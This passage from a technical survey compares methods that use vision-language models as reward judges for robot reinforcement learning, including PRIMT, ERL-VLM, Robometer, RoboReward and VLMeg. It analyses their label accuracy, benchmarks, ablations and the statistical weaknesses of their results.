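| Gemini's "equal" answers | 3.0% | 11.4% | 35.5% | 10.3% | |

PLARE and RL-VLM-F learned from the same labels, so the three frames cannot explain the 8.3-point difference between them. PLARE's lack of a reward model may explain it, but Luu and colleagues also suggest that RL-VLM-F's reward model needed more tuning for fixed recordings. For each task, PLARE used the best of several dropout rates (the share of network units switched off at random during training). With a rate of 0.25 on every task, PLARE averages 68.7%, so this choice accounts for little of its lead.

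Gemini's labels were about equally accurate on the drawer and sweeping tasks, but training on them instead of exact labels lowered success by 2 points on the drawer task and by more than 18 on sweeping. This fits the theory that the harm depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong as well as how many.

The trial also compared discarding "equal" answers with training on them as ties. Discarding them worked better on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 points, though each difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The gain was largest on the plate task, where Gemini answered "equal" most often. That task also had the most accurate labels. If the accuracy figures leave out "equal" answers, a plate query provided up to 0.19 bits of information, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 on the other tasks, even though more than a third of plate queries produced no preference.

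### Pictures for one judge and numbers for another

PRIMT, a system by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, trains agents on the combined answers of the two judges from its label audit: the VLM that sees frames and the text model that reads numbers. GPT-4o serves as both judges. Each judge answers several times and states its confidence from 0 to 1. PRIMT takes the majority answer and averages that answer's share of the votes with the confidence stated for it.

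If the two judges agree and at least one is confident, PRIMT accepts their answer. If they disagree, it gives the VLM more weight when the frames look different, and the text model more weight when one rollout is much jerkier than the other. The rules use a form of logic in which statements can be partly true, and "x and y" has the strength $\max(0, x+y-1)$. For example, if the VLM picks A with confidence 0.9 and the visual difference scores 0.8, the support for A is 0.7. If the text model picks B with confidence 0.8 and the difference in movement scores 0.6, the support for B is 0.4, so A wins when the two rules have equal weights. When both judges lack confidence, the rules favour abstaining.

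PRIMT also adds two kinds of synthetic rollout. Before training, a language model writes a plan and turns it into code for moving the robot. Running this code from different starting positions produces 200 rollouts. Some complete the task, while others approach the button but miss it. These rollouts give the judge something to compare with an untrained agent's random movements, much as SPEAR's warm-up reward does.

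During training, the language model also edits preferred rollouts to make them slightly worse, for example by adding a hesitation before a grasp. PRIMT keeps an edited version only if the text model agrees that it is worse. The reward model then gets an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{edited}} \log\!\big(1+e^{\,r(s'_t)-r(s_t)}\big) + \sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{edited}} \big(r(s_t)-r(s'_t)\big)^2$$

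Here $s_t$ is a state in the original rollout and $s'_t$ is the corresponding state in the edited one. The first sum lowers the reward of the edited steps relative to the originals, and the second keeps the other rewards the same. An ordinary label on a 100-step segment specifies only which total should be higher, while the edit also indicates which steps should account for the difference.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained agents on eight walking and manipulation tasks, with five runs each and up to 20,000 labels per run. PRIMT beat every other method that used a model as the judge. Its final performance was higher than RL-VLM-F's by 95% on the Meta-World tasks, 117% on those from ManiSkill, another manipulation benchmark, and 68% on the two walking tasks. In a preliminary test with two arms fitting a peg into a hole, PRIMT succeeded 64% of the time, RL-VLM-F 33% and a method with exact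 labels 78%.

RL-VLM-F received the same frames and the same style of prompt as PRIMT's VLM in this trial, so better pictures cannot account for the difference. The ablations, on opening a door and picking up an object, help to separate the other causes:

- **No synthetic rollouts at the start.** Agents learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level.
- **No edited rollouts, or no additional loss.** Final performance fell considerably in both cases.
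- **No rules for combining the judges.** When PRIMT simply took the more confident judge's answer, performance fell sharply.

A separate baseline that gave GPT-4o the frames and the numbers in one prompt did poorly. This suggests that more information in a query can make the judge worse, although that baseline also lacked the synthetic rollouts. No ablation removed one of the two judges and kept everything else the same, so the trial does not show how much a second kind of evidence helps.

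The edited rollouts also depended on their special loss. On door opening, the learned reward matched the true reward with an $R^2$ of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a constant. Without edited rollouts it was 0.15. With edited rollouts but without the additional loss it was −1.19. (On stacking cubes, both variants were far below zero.)

PRIMT cost about $120 on average for the Meta-World tasks, compared with $84 for RL-VLM-F, and training took 6.8 hours instead of 4.3. That is a small increase for a method that questions two judges several times about each pair. Switching to the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94% but lowered performance by 16% to 26%. PRIMT's text judge also needs measured positions, so the method can't learn a reward from pictures alone, as RL-VLM-F can.

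### Rating one segment at a time

ERL-VLM, the system behind Luu and colleagues' coarse ratings, shows its judge only one segment at a time, so the judge doesn't have to compare near-identical rollouts. If two segments both show a closed drawer, the judge can rate both "bad".

Ratings can also provide more information than comparisons early on. Suppose 5% of the stored images show an open drawer and the judge never makes a mistake. A rating of "open" or "closed" provides up to 0.29 bits about one image. A random pair contains one open and one closed drawer 9.5% of the time, so a comparison provides about 0.095 bits about which image is better, if abstentions count as zero. But ratings don't distinguish between states in the same category, so if a gripper 10 cm from the handle and one 15 cm away are both "bad", the agent can't learn from the ratings to prefer the closer one.

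ERL-VLM's absolute-error loss reduces the influence of ratings to which the reward model gives a low probability. For the lowest-scoring segment in a batch, with three categories of equal width, the rating formula gives "bad" a probability of 43% and "good" a probability of 22%. A "good" label pushes its own category's score 1.4 times as hard as a "bad" label would under cross-entropy, but only 0.7 times as hard under the absolute-error loss. This limits the damage from a mistaken "good", but it also weakens a correct "good" that had a low predicted probability, and early in training those are the most valuable ratings. Balanced batches, the system's other main change, help offset this. Label smoothing did not help ERL-VLM, which is consistent with RIME's results on planted errors.

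ERL-VLM had its largest advantage over RL-VLM-F on the household tasks in ALFRED, but it could also get more labels from each query. It showed the judge a sequence of actions and asked for a rating of every step, whereas RL-VLM-F got at most one label from each pair of sequences.

The prompts also differed. ERL-VLM's prompt allowed an "average" rating when, for example, the target object came into view, while RL-VLM-F's asked only which sequence better achieved the goal. Luu and colleagues credit their prompt for some of the results, including agents that outperformed those trained on ALFRED's own reward for picking up and placing objects. The advantage on these tasks therefore comes from ratings, extra labels and partial credit together.

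In this test, both methods started with three human demonstrations of each task, not just a random agent's behaviour. They used about 1,000 of their 1,500 queries to train the reward model before practice began.

On a physical robot, Luu and colleagues collected 50 human demonstrations per task and had Gemini rate them. The policy trained on these ratings opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for one trained on a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for one trained by imitation. All the recordings showed people performing the task, so this test also didn't require Gemini to rate an untrained agent's behavior.

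### Ranking three to five images

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, ask for a full ranking of $K$ images, where $K$ is three, four or five. To train on rankings, they use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. With the images numbered from best to worst and $r_k$ as the learned reward of image $k$, the probability of the ranking is

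$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose three images show a drawer open, half open and closed, with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The model picks the open drawer first with probability 2.72 / 5.37 = 0.51, then the half-open one with probability 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.62. The correct ranking has a probability of 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32, and the reverse ranking has a probability of 0.07.

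If the judge gives the correct ranking, training pushes the open drawer's reward up by 0.49 and the closed drawer's down by 0.56. It pushes the half-open drawer's reward up by only 0.07, because that drawer lost the first choice but won the second. With only two images, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The trial covered opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button in Meta-World. Agents practised for 100,000 steps, the first 9,000 of which used PEBBLE's exploration. After that, GPT-5.6 Luna answered four queries per 500-step episode, or 728 in total. RL-VLM-F needed 1,456 calls for the same number of pairs because it uses two prompts per pair. The BT-Kwise baseline collected rankings in the same way but broke each one into pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. Another baseline used a single forced choice between two images.

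The table gives average success at the end of training over five runs. The averages across tasks are calculated from Katkuri and colleagues' figures.

| Method | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| BT-Kwise, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
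| BT-Kwise, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| BT-Kwise, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Forced choice, 2 images | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F, 2 images | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

The best Plackett-Luce result, 86%, is for four images on the drawer task, where both pairwise methods did slightly better. On the door and button tasks, the best ranking results are higher than the pairwise ones, but they are the best of six. The standard errors on these two tasks are mostly between 10 and 20 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between Plackett-Luce and BT-Kwise after correcting for the number of tests. The largest gap, 26% against 7% on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045 before the correction and 0.405 after.

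Each ranking of four images implies six comparisons, which gives about 4,400 per run, compared with 728 for the pairwise methods. The extra comparisons led to no clear improvement. Too few training steps cannot be the whole explanation, since the oracle baseline reached 100% on the door and 88% on the button in the same number of steps.

Katkuri and colleagues also tried one ranking of three images per episode on the drawer task, and call the findings preliminary. With 182 queries, BT-Kwise averaged 55% and Plackett-Luce 49%, with the five Plackett-Luce runs ending at 0%, 65%, 15%, 85% and 80%. Katkuri and colleagues note that two of these runs equalled or beat the matching RL-VLM-F run, and that the difference from RL-VLM-F's 92% average was not statistically significant. With only five runs that vary this much, even a large real difference may not reach significance. The trial also had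 no run with 182 pairwise queries, which is needed to test whether one ranking can replace several comparisons.

### When longer queries help

A longer list contains more useful comparisons, but also more pairs that look alike. Suppose again that 5% of the stored images show an open drawer and the rest show a closed one. If the program picks images at random, an average query contains:

| Images per query | Chance of seeing both states | Open–closed pairs | Closed–closed pairs |
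|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.57 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.95 | 9.0 |

The proportion of closed–closed pairs stays at 90%. Using five images instead of two gives ten times as many useful comparisons for 2.5 times as many images. These comparisons overlap, though, because noticing the open drawer in a list with four closed ones settles four comparisons at once.

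The trouble is what happens to the closed drawers. RL-VLM-F's judge can abstain on a pair, but Katkuri and colleagues told theirs to give a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". The judge then has to rank four closed drawers by guesswork or by something irrelevant, such as the height of the gripper. A consistent preference for raised grippers would produce six comparisons that all push the reward in the same wrong direction. (The robot was transparent in this trial, which should reduce the risk.)

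One remedy would be to let the judge name a clear winner and leave the rest unranked. The Plackett-Luce model can handle this by using only its first factor, the probability of choosing the winner from the whole list. Katkuri and colleagues did not test partial rankings.

They did try choosing images from different stages of the task. With one ranking of three images per episode, this raised success on the drawer task from 27% to 93% across three runs. RL-VLM-F reached about the same rate with eight times as many calls. Three runs is a small sample, and the paper does not explain how the program recognised the stages. If it used the drawer's true position, a system without access to the simulator could not use the same method. Still, the gain is far larger than any from lengthening the list, and it fits SPEAR's finding that distinguishability matters more than uncertainty. On the door task,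 where the program also chose varied images, five rankings per episode instead of one raised average success from 25% to 62%, but one of the three runs stayed at 10%.

Extra frames from a rollout help in a similar way if they show something that differs between the rollouts. Three frames from each rollout can show that one arm approached the handle and retreated. If both arms only wave above a closed drawer, the six frames give the judge no better basis for choosing. VARP's line fits a whole path into one picture, but two random paths may look different without either being better.

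### The same baseline with very different results

The five trials differ too much in their judges and tasks for anyone to rank the methods. All five used RL-VLM-F as a baseline, and its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Trial | Judge | Labelling budget | RL-VLM-F on the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARP | GPT-4o | Not stated | Below 50% |
| PLARE | Gemini | 10,000 queries | 67% |
| PRIMT | GPT-4o | Up to 20,000 labels | Not tested |
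| ERL-VLM | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 10,000 queries | About equal to ERL-VLM |
| Rankings | GPT-5.6 Luna | 728 queries | 92% |

In SPEAR's trial, with InternVL3-78B as the judge, RL-VLM-F succeeded 34% of the time on the drawer task after a million steps and 4,000 queries. In the ranking trial, it reached 92% with a tenth of the steps and less than a fifth of the queries. The newer judge may explain some of the difference, but Katkuri and colleagues also made the robot transparent, chose a camera position for each task and told the judge to prefer the drawer that was visibly farther open. They needed several attempts to find tasks and camera settings that worked, and their judges struggled with scenes involving grasping. Success rates on tasks chosen this way are probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen Meta-World tasks.

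Changing the judge can also determine whether a method works. Katkuri and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B produced no successful policy in early tests on a simple reaching task. Wu and colleagues used a model of the same name and size to train a physical robot, but with different prompts and a warm-up reward.

Results can differ even with the original code. When Luu and colleagues re-ran RL-VLM-F for the ERL-VLM trial, its results matched the published ones on the drawer and sweeping tasks but were worse on soccer. The CLIP and RoboCLIP baselines did better than Wang and colleagues had reported.

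## Benchmarks of recorded behaviour: general judges and judges trained for the task

Testing a judge by training an agent takes a lot of resources, and the result also depends on the camera, the prompt and the learning algorithm. A benchmark of recorded behaviour avoids these problems by testing every judge on the same recordings, which have a known order or score, and counting the mistakes. The label audits worked similarly, but each covered only a few judges and tasks, while benchmarks compare many judges on many robots.

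With enough recordings, researchers can also train a judge. RL-VLM-F and most of its successors used general-purpose models without further training. Since early 2025, several groups have trained models specifically to judge robots. Their main obstacle is that most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, and a judge also has to recognise failure.

### Pairs that need no human labels

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge on recordings from Meta-World. It uses CLIP to turn a video and an instruction into vectors, which another network combines into a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such scores into a preference. VLP cannot answer in text, so it isn't a VLM in the sense used here, but it does the same job.

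Nobody had to label the pairs. For each task, a hand-written controller produced expert attempts, and medium attempts that stopped after half of the task's stages (for the drawer, after gripping the handle). Random actions provided the worst attempts. Three rules then gave the labels:

- **Same task, matching instruction.** The attempt from the higher level wins.
- **Same task, instruction for another task.** The two attempts tie.
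- **Different tasks.** The attempt at the task in the instruction wins, even if it is random and the other is an expert's.

A judge can follow the last rule by recognising the drawer while ignoring what the arm does. The rules also provide little information about near-ties, because the three levels are far apart and don't rank one random attempt above another.

After training on 45 tasks, VLP labelled pairs from five others. On average, 97.4% of its labels agreed with Meta-World's reward. Liu, Bai and colleagues then trained policies on fixed recordings, with 100 labels per task. The table shows success rates over five runs for a method that fits a reward model before training the policy.

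| Task | VLP's label accuracy | Exact labels | VLP's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 93% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Close drawer | 96% | 49.3% | 64.9% |
| Open window | 98% | 62.4% | 69.7% |
| Close door | 100% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Close faucet | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

VLP did better than the exact labels on precisely the tasks where it disagreed with them. Liu, Bai and colleagues suspect that the hand-written rewards for these tasks describe the goal poorly, as Wang and colleagues had suspected for sweeping. But if they measured accuracy on the 100 training labels, VLP's labels differed from the exact ones in only seven cases for the button, four for the drawer and two for the window. Two labels are unlikely to have raised success on the window task by seven points, and the variation between runs was about as large. The gain on the button task is harder to explain by chance.

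### Robometer's data and training goals

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger judge from the open VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. Their collection, RBM-1M, has just over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people doing household tasks. This count is slightly inflated because it includes several camera views of some attempts and the separate steps of long ones. For example, 34,098 recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 entries. About 13% of the entries come from collections that contain both failures and successes.

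Successful demonstrations are easy to score automatically. If a video has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress score of

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

so the fourth of eight frames scores 0.5. In a drawer demonstration where the gripper needs half the time to reach the handle, a closed drawer with the gripper on its handle would also score 0.5. A judge trained on these scores can therefore give credit for approaching the handle, which a VLM asked whether the drawer is open may not do. (It also learns to give credit for time that the demonstrator spent hesitating.)

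This method does not work for failures, because a robot may nearly finish a task and then drop the object. Robometer therefore has two main training goals. It predicts progress after every frame, and it predicts which of two whole rollouts better follows the instruction. Most failures enter the training only through the comparisons, which need an order but no score. A third, smaller goal is to predict whether each frame shows a completed task. The total loss is the plain sum

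$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The comparisons come from three sources. Some pair a better attempt with a worse one at the same task. Others pair attempts at different tasks, as in VLP, and the attempt at the wrong task also gets a progress score of zero throughout. The rest use video rewind, which plays part of a successful video backwards, so that an opening drawer closes again. The original video is preferred, and the progress scores fall over the rewound frames.

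Robometer always receives eight frames per rollout, so it cannot use video length as a clue to quality. When Robometer is used to train an agent, it scores one rollout at a time, and the progress it predicts serves as the reward. The comparisons are used only earlier, to train Robometer itself, and no new reward model is needed for each task.

### A clock would pass one of the tests

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities. The scenes were not in its training data, but the data did include some of the same kinds of robot. They used two main measures. One is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The other is Kendall's $\tau$, which covers failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

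$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. The following table shows what each part of the training contributed.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Average score gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
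| Progress and comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The three judges differ greatly in how well they rank attempts, but their correlations with time are nearly the same. A judge that ignored the image and reported only the elapsed time would have a perfect correlation of 1. High correlations on successful demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell success from failure. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen3-VL-4B on another collection of robot failures, it reached a correlation of 0.73 but a $\tau$ of only 0.10.

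Comparisons improved the ranking even without recorded failures, because rewound videos and wrong instructions served as artificial ones. These artificial failures were evidently useful for more than replacing missing data, since leaving out the rewound videos lowered $\tau$ from 0.64 to 0.48, while leaving out the pairs of better and worse attempts lowered it only to 0.585.

Seeing both rollouts together also helped the judge. When it scored them separately and only the Bradley-Terry loss linked the scores, as in VLP's training, $\tau$ was 0.325. Liang and colleagues explain that a model that sees both videos can look for details that differ. Similarly, untrained VLMs judged robot paths better when they saw all the paths in one picture.

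### Robometer against RL-VLM-F's prompt

Liang and colleagues also compared Robometer's preferences with those of GPT-5-mini, using a version of RL-VLM-F's prompt. Each pair showed two attempts at the same task that differed in quality. The table gives label accuracies.

| Recordings | GPT-5-mini, RL-VLM-F's prompt | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| USC, Franka arm | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| USC, two Koch arms | 54.4% | 79.4% |
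| USC, Trossen arms | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| USC, xArm | 48.6% | 88.9% |
| MIT, Franka arm | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| UT Dallas, SO-101 arm | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 55.5% | 82.5% |

On pairs of attempts at different tasks, the averages were 65.1% and 97.6%.

GPT-5-mini judged each attempt from its last frame alone, while Robometer used eight frames. As in VARP's test of drawn paths, the last frame leaves out what happened earlier, so the comparison mixes the effect of Robometer's special training with the effect of seeing more of the attempt. Giving GPT-5-mini the same eight frames would separate the two effects.

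Another result suggests that the missing frames are only part of the explanation. In a method called GVL, GPT-5-mini saw frames from the whole video in shuffled order and estimated the progress in each. Its final scores ranked the attempts with a $\tau$ of 0.19, which would mean about 60% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. But GPT-5-mini was scoring attempts rather than comparing them, and scoring had also worked worse in RL-VLM-F. Shuffling the frames also makes motion harder to follow.

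Abstentions may also have lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy. The prompt allowed it to abstain by answering −1, and Liang and colleagues do not say how they counted these answers. If they counted them as errors and GPT-5-mini abstained on 30% of pairs, it was right on 79% of the others. In that case, RL-VLM-F would have discarded the abstentions and trained on fairly good labels.

The figures for some robots also rest on less evidence than they seem to. Liang and colleagues report 500 random comparisons per set, but the USC Franka set has only 24 recordings of four tasks. Each task has two attempts at each of three quality levels, so only 48 same-task pairs differ in quality. The published accuracies match 25 and 36 correct answers out of 48, and one of them, 52.1%, is not possible with 500 comparisons. Robometer's lead on that set is therefore only 11 pairs, many of which share a recording. Robometer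 leads in all six sets, which is much better evidence than its lead in this one.

### RoboReward: failures made from successes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) came out in January 2026, two months before Robometer. It introduced a benchmark and two judges that score a whole rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Each judge scores one rollout at a time, without comparing it to another.

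They too had to make failures from successful recordings, which they did in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** In one video, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on a stove. If the instruction asks for the pepper to go on a shelf, the video shows partial success. If it asks for the robot to clean the pot, the video shows none. A chain of language models and VLMs describes each video, invents such instructions and checks the resulting scores.
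- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the recording ends before the robot has finished.

The dataset also includes recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks they choose. These recordings include many natural failures. The full dataset has 45,072 training examples and 2,831 test examples, all of the latter checked by a person.

The benchmark's main measure is the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared 22 models, including these:

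| Judge | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

The two RoboReward models are Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B after training on the new examples. The larger one has the highest score in the table, but GPT-5 mini comes close without that training, and newer general models may well have overtaken both.

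The label audits left open whether VLMs misjudge robots because their image encoders lose detail, and the gain from training helps answer this. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged and retrained only the parts after it, yet the 8B model's error fell from 0.892 to 0.665. The encoder must already have passed on enough information for that improvement. But some of the gain may only come from learning what scores of 3 or 4 mean, which would not help in a comparison.

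RoboReward also had an advantage on its own benchmark, because most of the test examples came from the same procedure as its training examples. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the 4B model without artificial failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena's natural attempts, however, its error was 0.797, slightly lower than the full model's 0.806, so the artificial failures did not help there. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues reply that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and so cannot show how well a judge performs on others. Robometer's results partly support this, since rewound videos improved its ranking of real failures on several robots.

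On Robometer's test recordings, RoboReward-4B had a $\tau$ of 0.50 and RoboReward-8B had 0.47, compared with Robometer's 0.64. The 8B model clearly outperformed the 4B model on the RoboReward benchmark, but not on these recordings. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger models' strong results on the RoboReward benchmark to its five-point scale and its focus on final scores. Testing on its own recordings gave Robometer an advantage, but it still had a $\tau$ of 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's examples, so its method accounts for some of the lead and its larger training collection for the rest.

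### Do better scores mean better agents?

A benchmark is useful for choosing a judge only if the judges that do well on it also train better agents. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a Qwen2.5-VL judge on the simulator's reward, saved it at several stages, and used each version to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the policy's final success rate was 0.83.

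This is encouraging, but the judges were mostly versions of one model at different stages of training. They are likely to make similar kinds of mistakes, with better versions making fewer. Two unrelated judges with the same accuracy may make quite different mistakes, and the experiments with planted errors showed how much the kind of mistake matters.

The same group also trained a physical robot arm with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

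| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The two VLM judges rank in the same order here as on the benchmark, where RoboReward-8B had the lower error, but with only two judges and two tasks that could easily happen by chance. The differences between the two judges in this table are large enough to matter in practice, but the gap between 80% and 90% is only two successes (16 and 18 out of 20).

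Liang and colleagues found a similar agreement for three versions of Robometer. The version that ranked recordings best also trained agents fastest on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs each. These agents started from scratch, which is rare in this research. But they were trained on tasks that an agent eventually learns from a success signal alone, so even a random policy must sometimes have closed the drawer. The trial therefore measures how much a good judge speeds up learning when an agent can already succeed by chance.

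In VLP's trial, however, more accurate labels did not always lead to higher success. On the faucet task, labels that agreed perfectly with the simulator's reward led to 51.1% success, while labels from LIV, an image-text similarity model, led to 62.3%. Variation between runs is large enough to explain much of this difference. Still, when the simulator's reward is a doubtful measure of the goal, a few points of agreement with it are weak evidence of which judge will train the better agent.

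### Uneven results and reliance on appearance

An average over many robots can hide very poor results on some of them. In the RoboReward benchmark, GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection of recordings and 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the 22 models on one collection, with an error of 0.395, but had an error of 1.491 on another. RoboReward-8B, which ranked first overall, had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The overall figure gives each collection equal weight, so RoboArena has little influence on it despite supplying more than a third of the test examples.

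Someone training a single robot needs to know how accurate a judge is on that robot, seen from the camera used in training. A benchmark's overall ranking is a poor substitute. Testing judges on a few dozen recordings of the robot's own successes and failures would probably be a better way to choose one, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

Judges may also learn to recognise what a scene looks like instead of what happens in it. If every recording of drawers came from one laboratory, a judge could match "open the drawer" to that laboratory's table. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues took half of their different-task pairs from within a single collection, where the background is less of a clue to the task.

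VLP shows a milder version of this problem. Its label accuracy was 97.0% both when the instruction named the object's correct colour and when it named a wrong one. Liu, Bai and colleagues present this as good generalisation, and it is harmless when only one drawer is in view. If a red and a blue drawer are both in view, a judge that ignores colour could reward an agent for opening the wrong one.

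The position of the robot's arm can mislead a judge even when it has nothing to do with the result. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, showed a VLM unobstructed images of a faucet and asked whether the robot had finished turning it. The VLM also received one image from before the task and one of the finished state. When the arm was in nearly the same position as in the finished example, the VLM was right about all ten successes and all ten failures. When the arm was somewhere else, it answered "not finished" for 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures, so its answers did not indicate whether the faucet had been turned.

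### Detecting success instead of grading progress

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that VLMs are being used for the wrong job. VLMs learn to answer questions about pictures, so in their view a VLM should say whether a task is finished and leave fine gradations of progress to something else. Their system, VLMeg, works as follows:

1. **Imagine success.** A video generator, adapted to the task with three to five expert videos, receives the first image of each attempt and produces a video of the robot succeeding from there.
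2. **Filter the attempts.** A small image encoder compares every image of the real attempt with the last part of the generated video. If none is similar enough, the attempt counts as a failure and the VLM is never asked.
3. **Pick one image.** Otherwise, the program selects the image most similar to the imagined success, which avoids images where the arm hides the object or is in an unusual position.
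4. **Ask the VLM.** GPT-5.5 sees the starting image, the imagined final image and the selected image, and answers 1 for finished or 0 for unfinished.

The agent's reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_{\text{explore},t} + 10\,R$$

where $R$ is the VLM's verdict on the whole attempt. The exploration term rewards the agent for following the generated video, image by image.

VLMeg's filter addresses the problem of an untrained agent by not querying the VLM while nothing useful is happening, and the number of queries rises as the agent improves. SPEAR instead tries to find pairs that the VLM can tell apart. On the tasks that Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked, the VLM's verdicts were also more accurate with the filter than when it always judged the last image.

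When agents were trained from scratch on 12 Meta-World tasks, VLMeg beat Robometer, RoboReward and three other trained judges. Its advantage was largest on tasks that need precise contact. Several of the other judges did fairly well on closing a door and closing a drawer.

This is poor evidence that verdicts on success are better than grades for progress, because VLMeg used expert videos and an exploration reward, while Robometer and RoboReward had neither. Robometer also trained its agents with a different learning algorithm. In VLMeg's ablations, the verdicts alone were too rare for efficient learning without the exploration term. Without the VLM, some agents copied the expert's arm movements and left the object untouched. VLMeg therefore still grades progress, but with a small image encoder instead of the VLM. A fair test would give Robometer the same exploration reward.

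RoboReward had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simulated tasks, a judge trained to predict only success or failure produced much worse agents than one trained to predict progress, whether on a continuous scale or in five steps. Exact success signals from the simulator worked well, so the judge's mistakes were the problem. An agent loses the whole reward when a success-or-failure judge misses a success, but loses little when a five-step judge gives a 4 instead of a 5.

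The two findings are compatible if VLMeg's verdicts were more accurate than those of the judge in RoboReward's experiment. VLMeg shows its VLM a carefully chosen image next to an example of success, while RoboReward's judge had to assess the whole video. On the faucet images with the arm in the right place, the example images raised the VLM's accuracy from 42% to 100%. Much of VLMeg's advantage may therefore come from how it prompts the VLM.

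### What a verdict on one rollout can teach

Unlike a comparison, a success verdict cannot distinguish between two failures, and a coarse rating has the same limitation. Systems that rely on verdicts therefore need either an extra reward for exploration, as in VLMeg, or an agent that already succeeds some of the time.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the second approach in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. Their system, RAW-Dream, trains a robot policy inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took given actions. The policy first learns from one or a few demonstrations of each new task. Qwen3-VL, with no further training, then classifies each simulated attempt in a group as a success or a failure.

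The learning algorithm turns these marks into relative scores within each group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the agent has no difference to learn from. The verdicts therefore act as comparisons, but only between successful and failed attempts.

False successes are a particular danger here because the world model can produce a video in which an object jumps into the gripper. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore generate a second video of the same actions, with different random noise, for every attempt that the VLM approves. If the VLM rejects the second video, they leave the attempt out of training. For example, if the VLM approves 30% of the videos of a useless action sequence and 90% of those of a good one, and its errors are independent, the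 check lowers these shares to 9% and 81%. The check does not catch errors that the VLM makes every time, such as mistaking a hovering gripper for one that has grasped the object.

This system raised success on unseen simulated tasks by 8.9% over a policy trained on one demonstration per task. On physical robots, it raised success by 21.7 percentage points over a policy trained on three.

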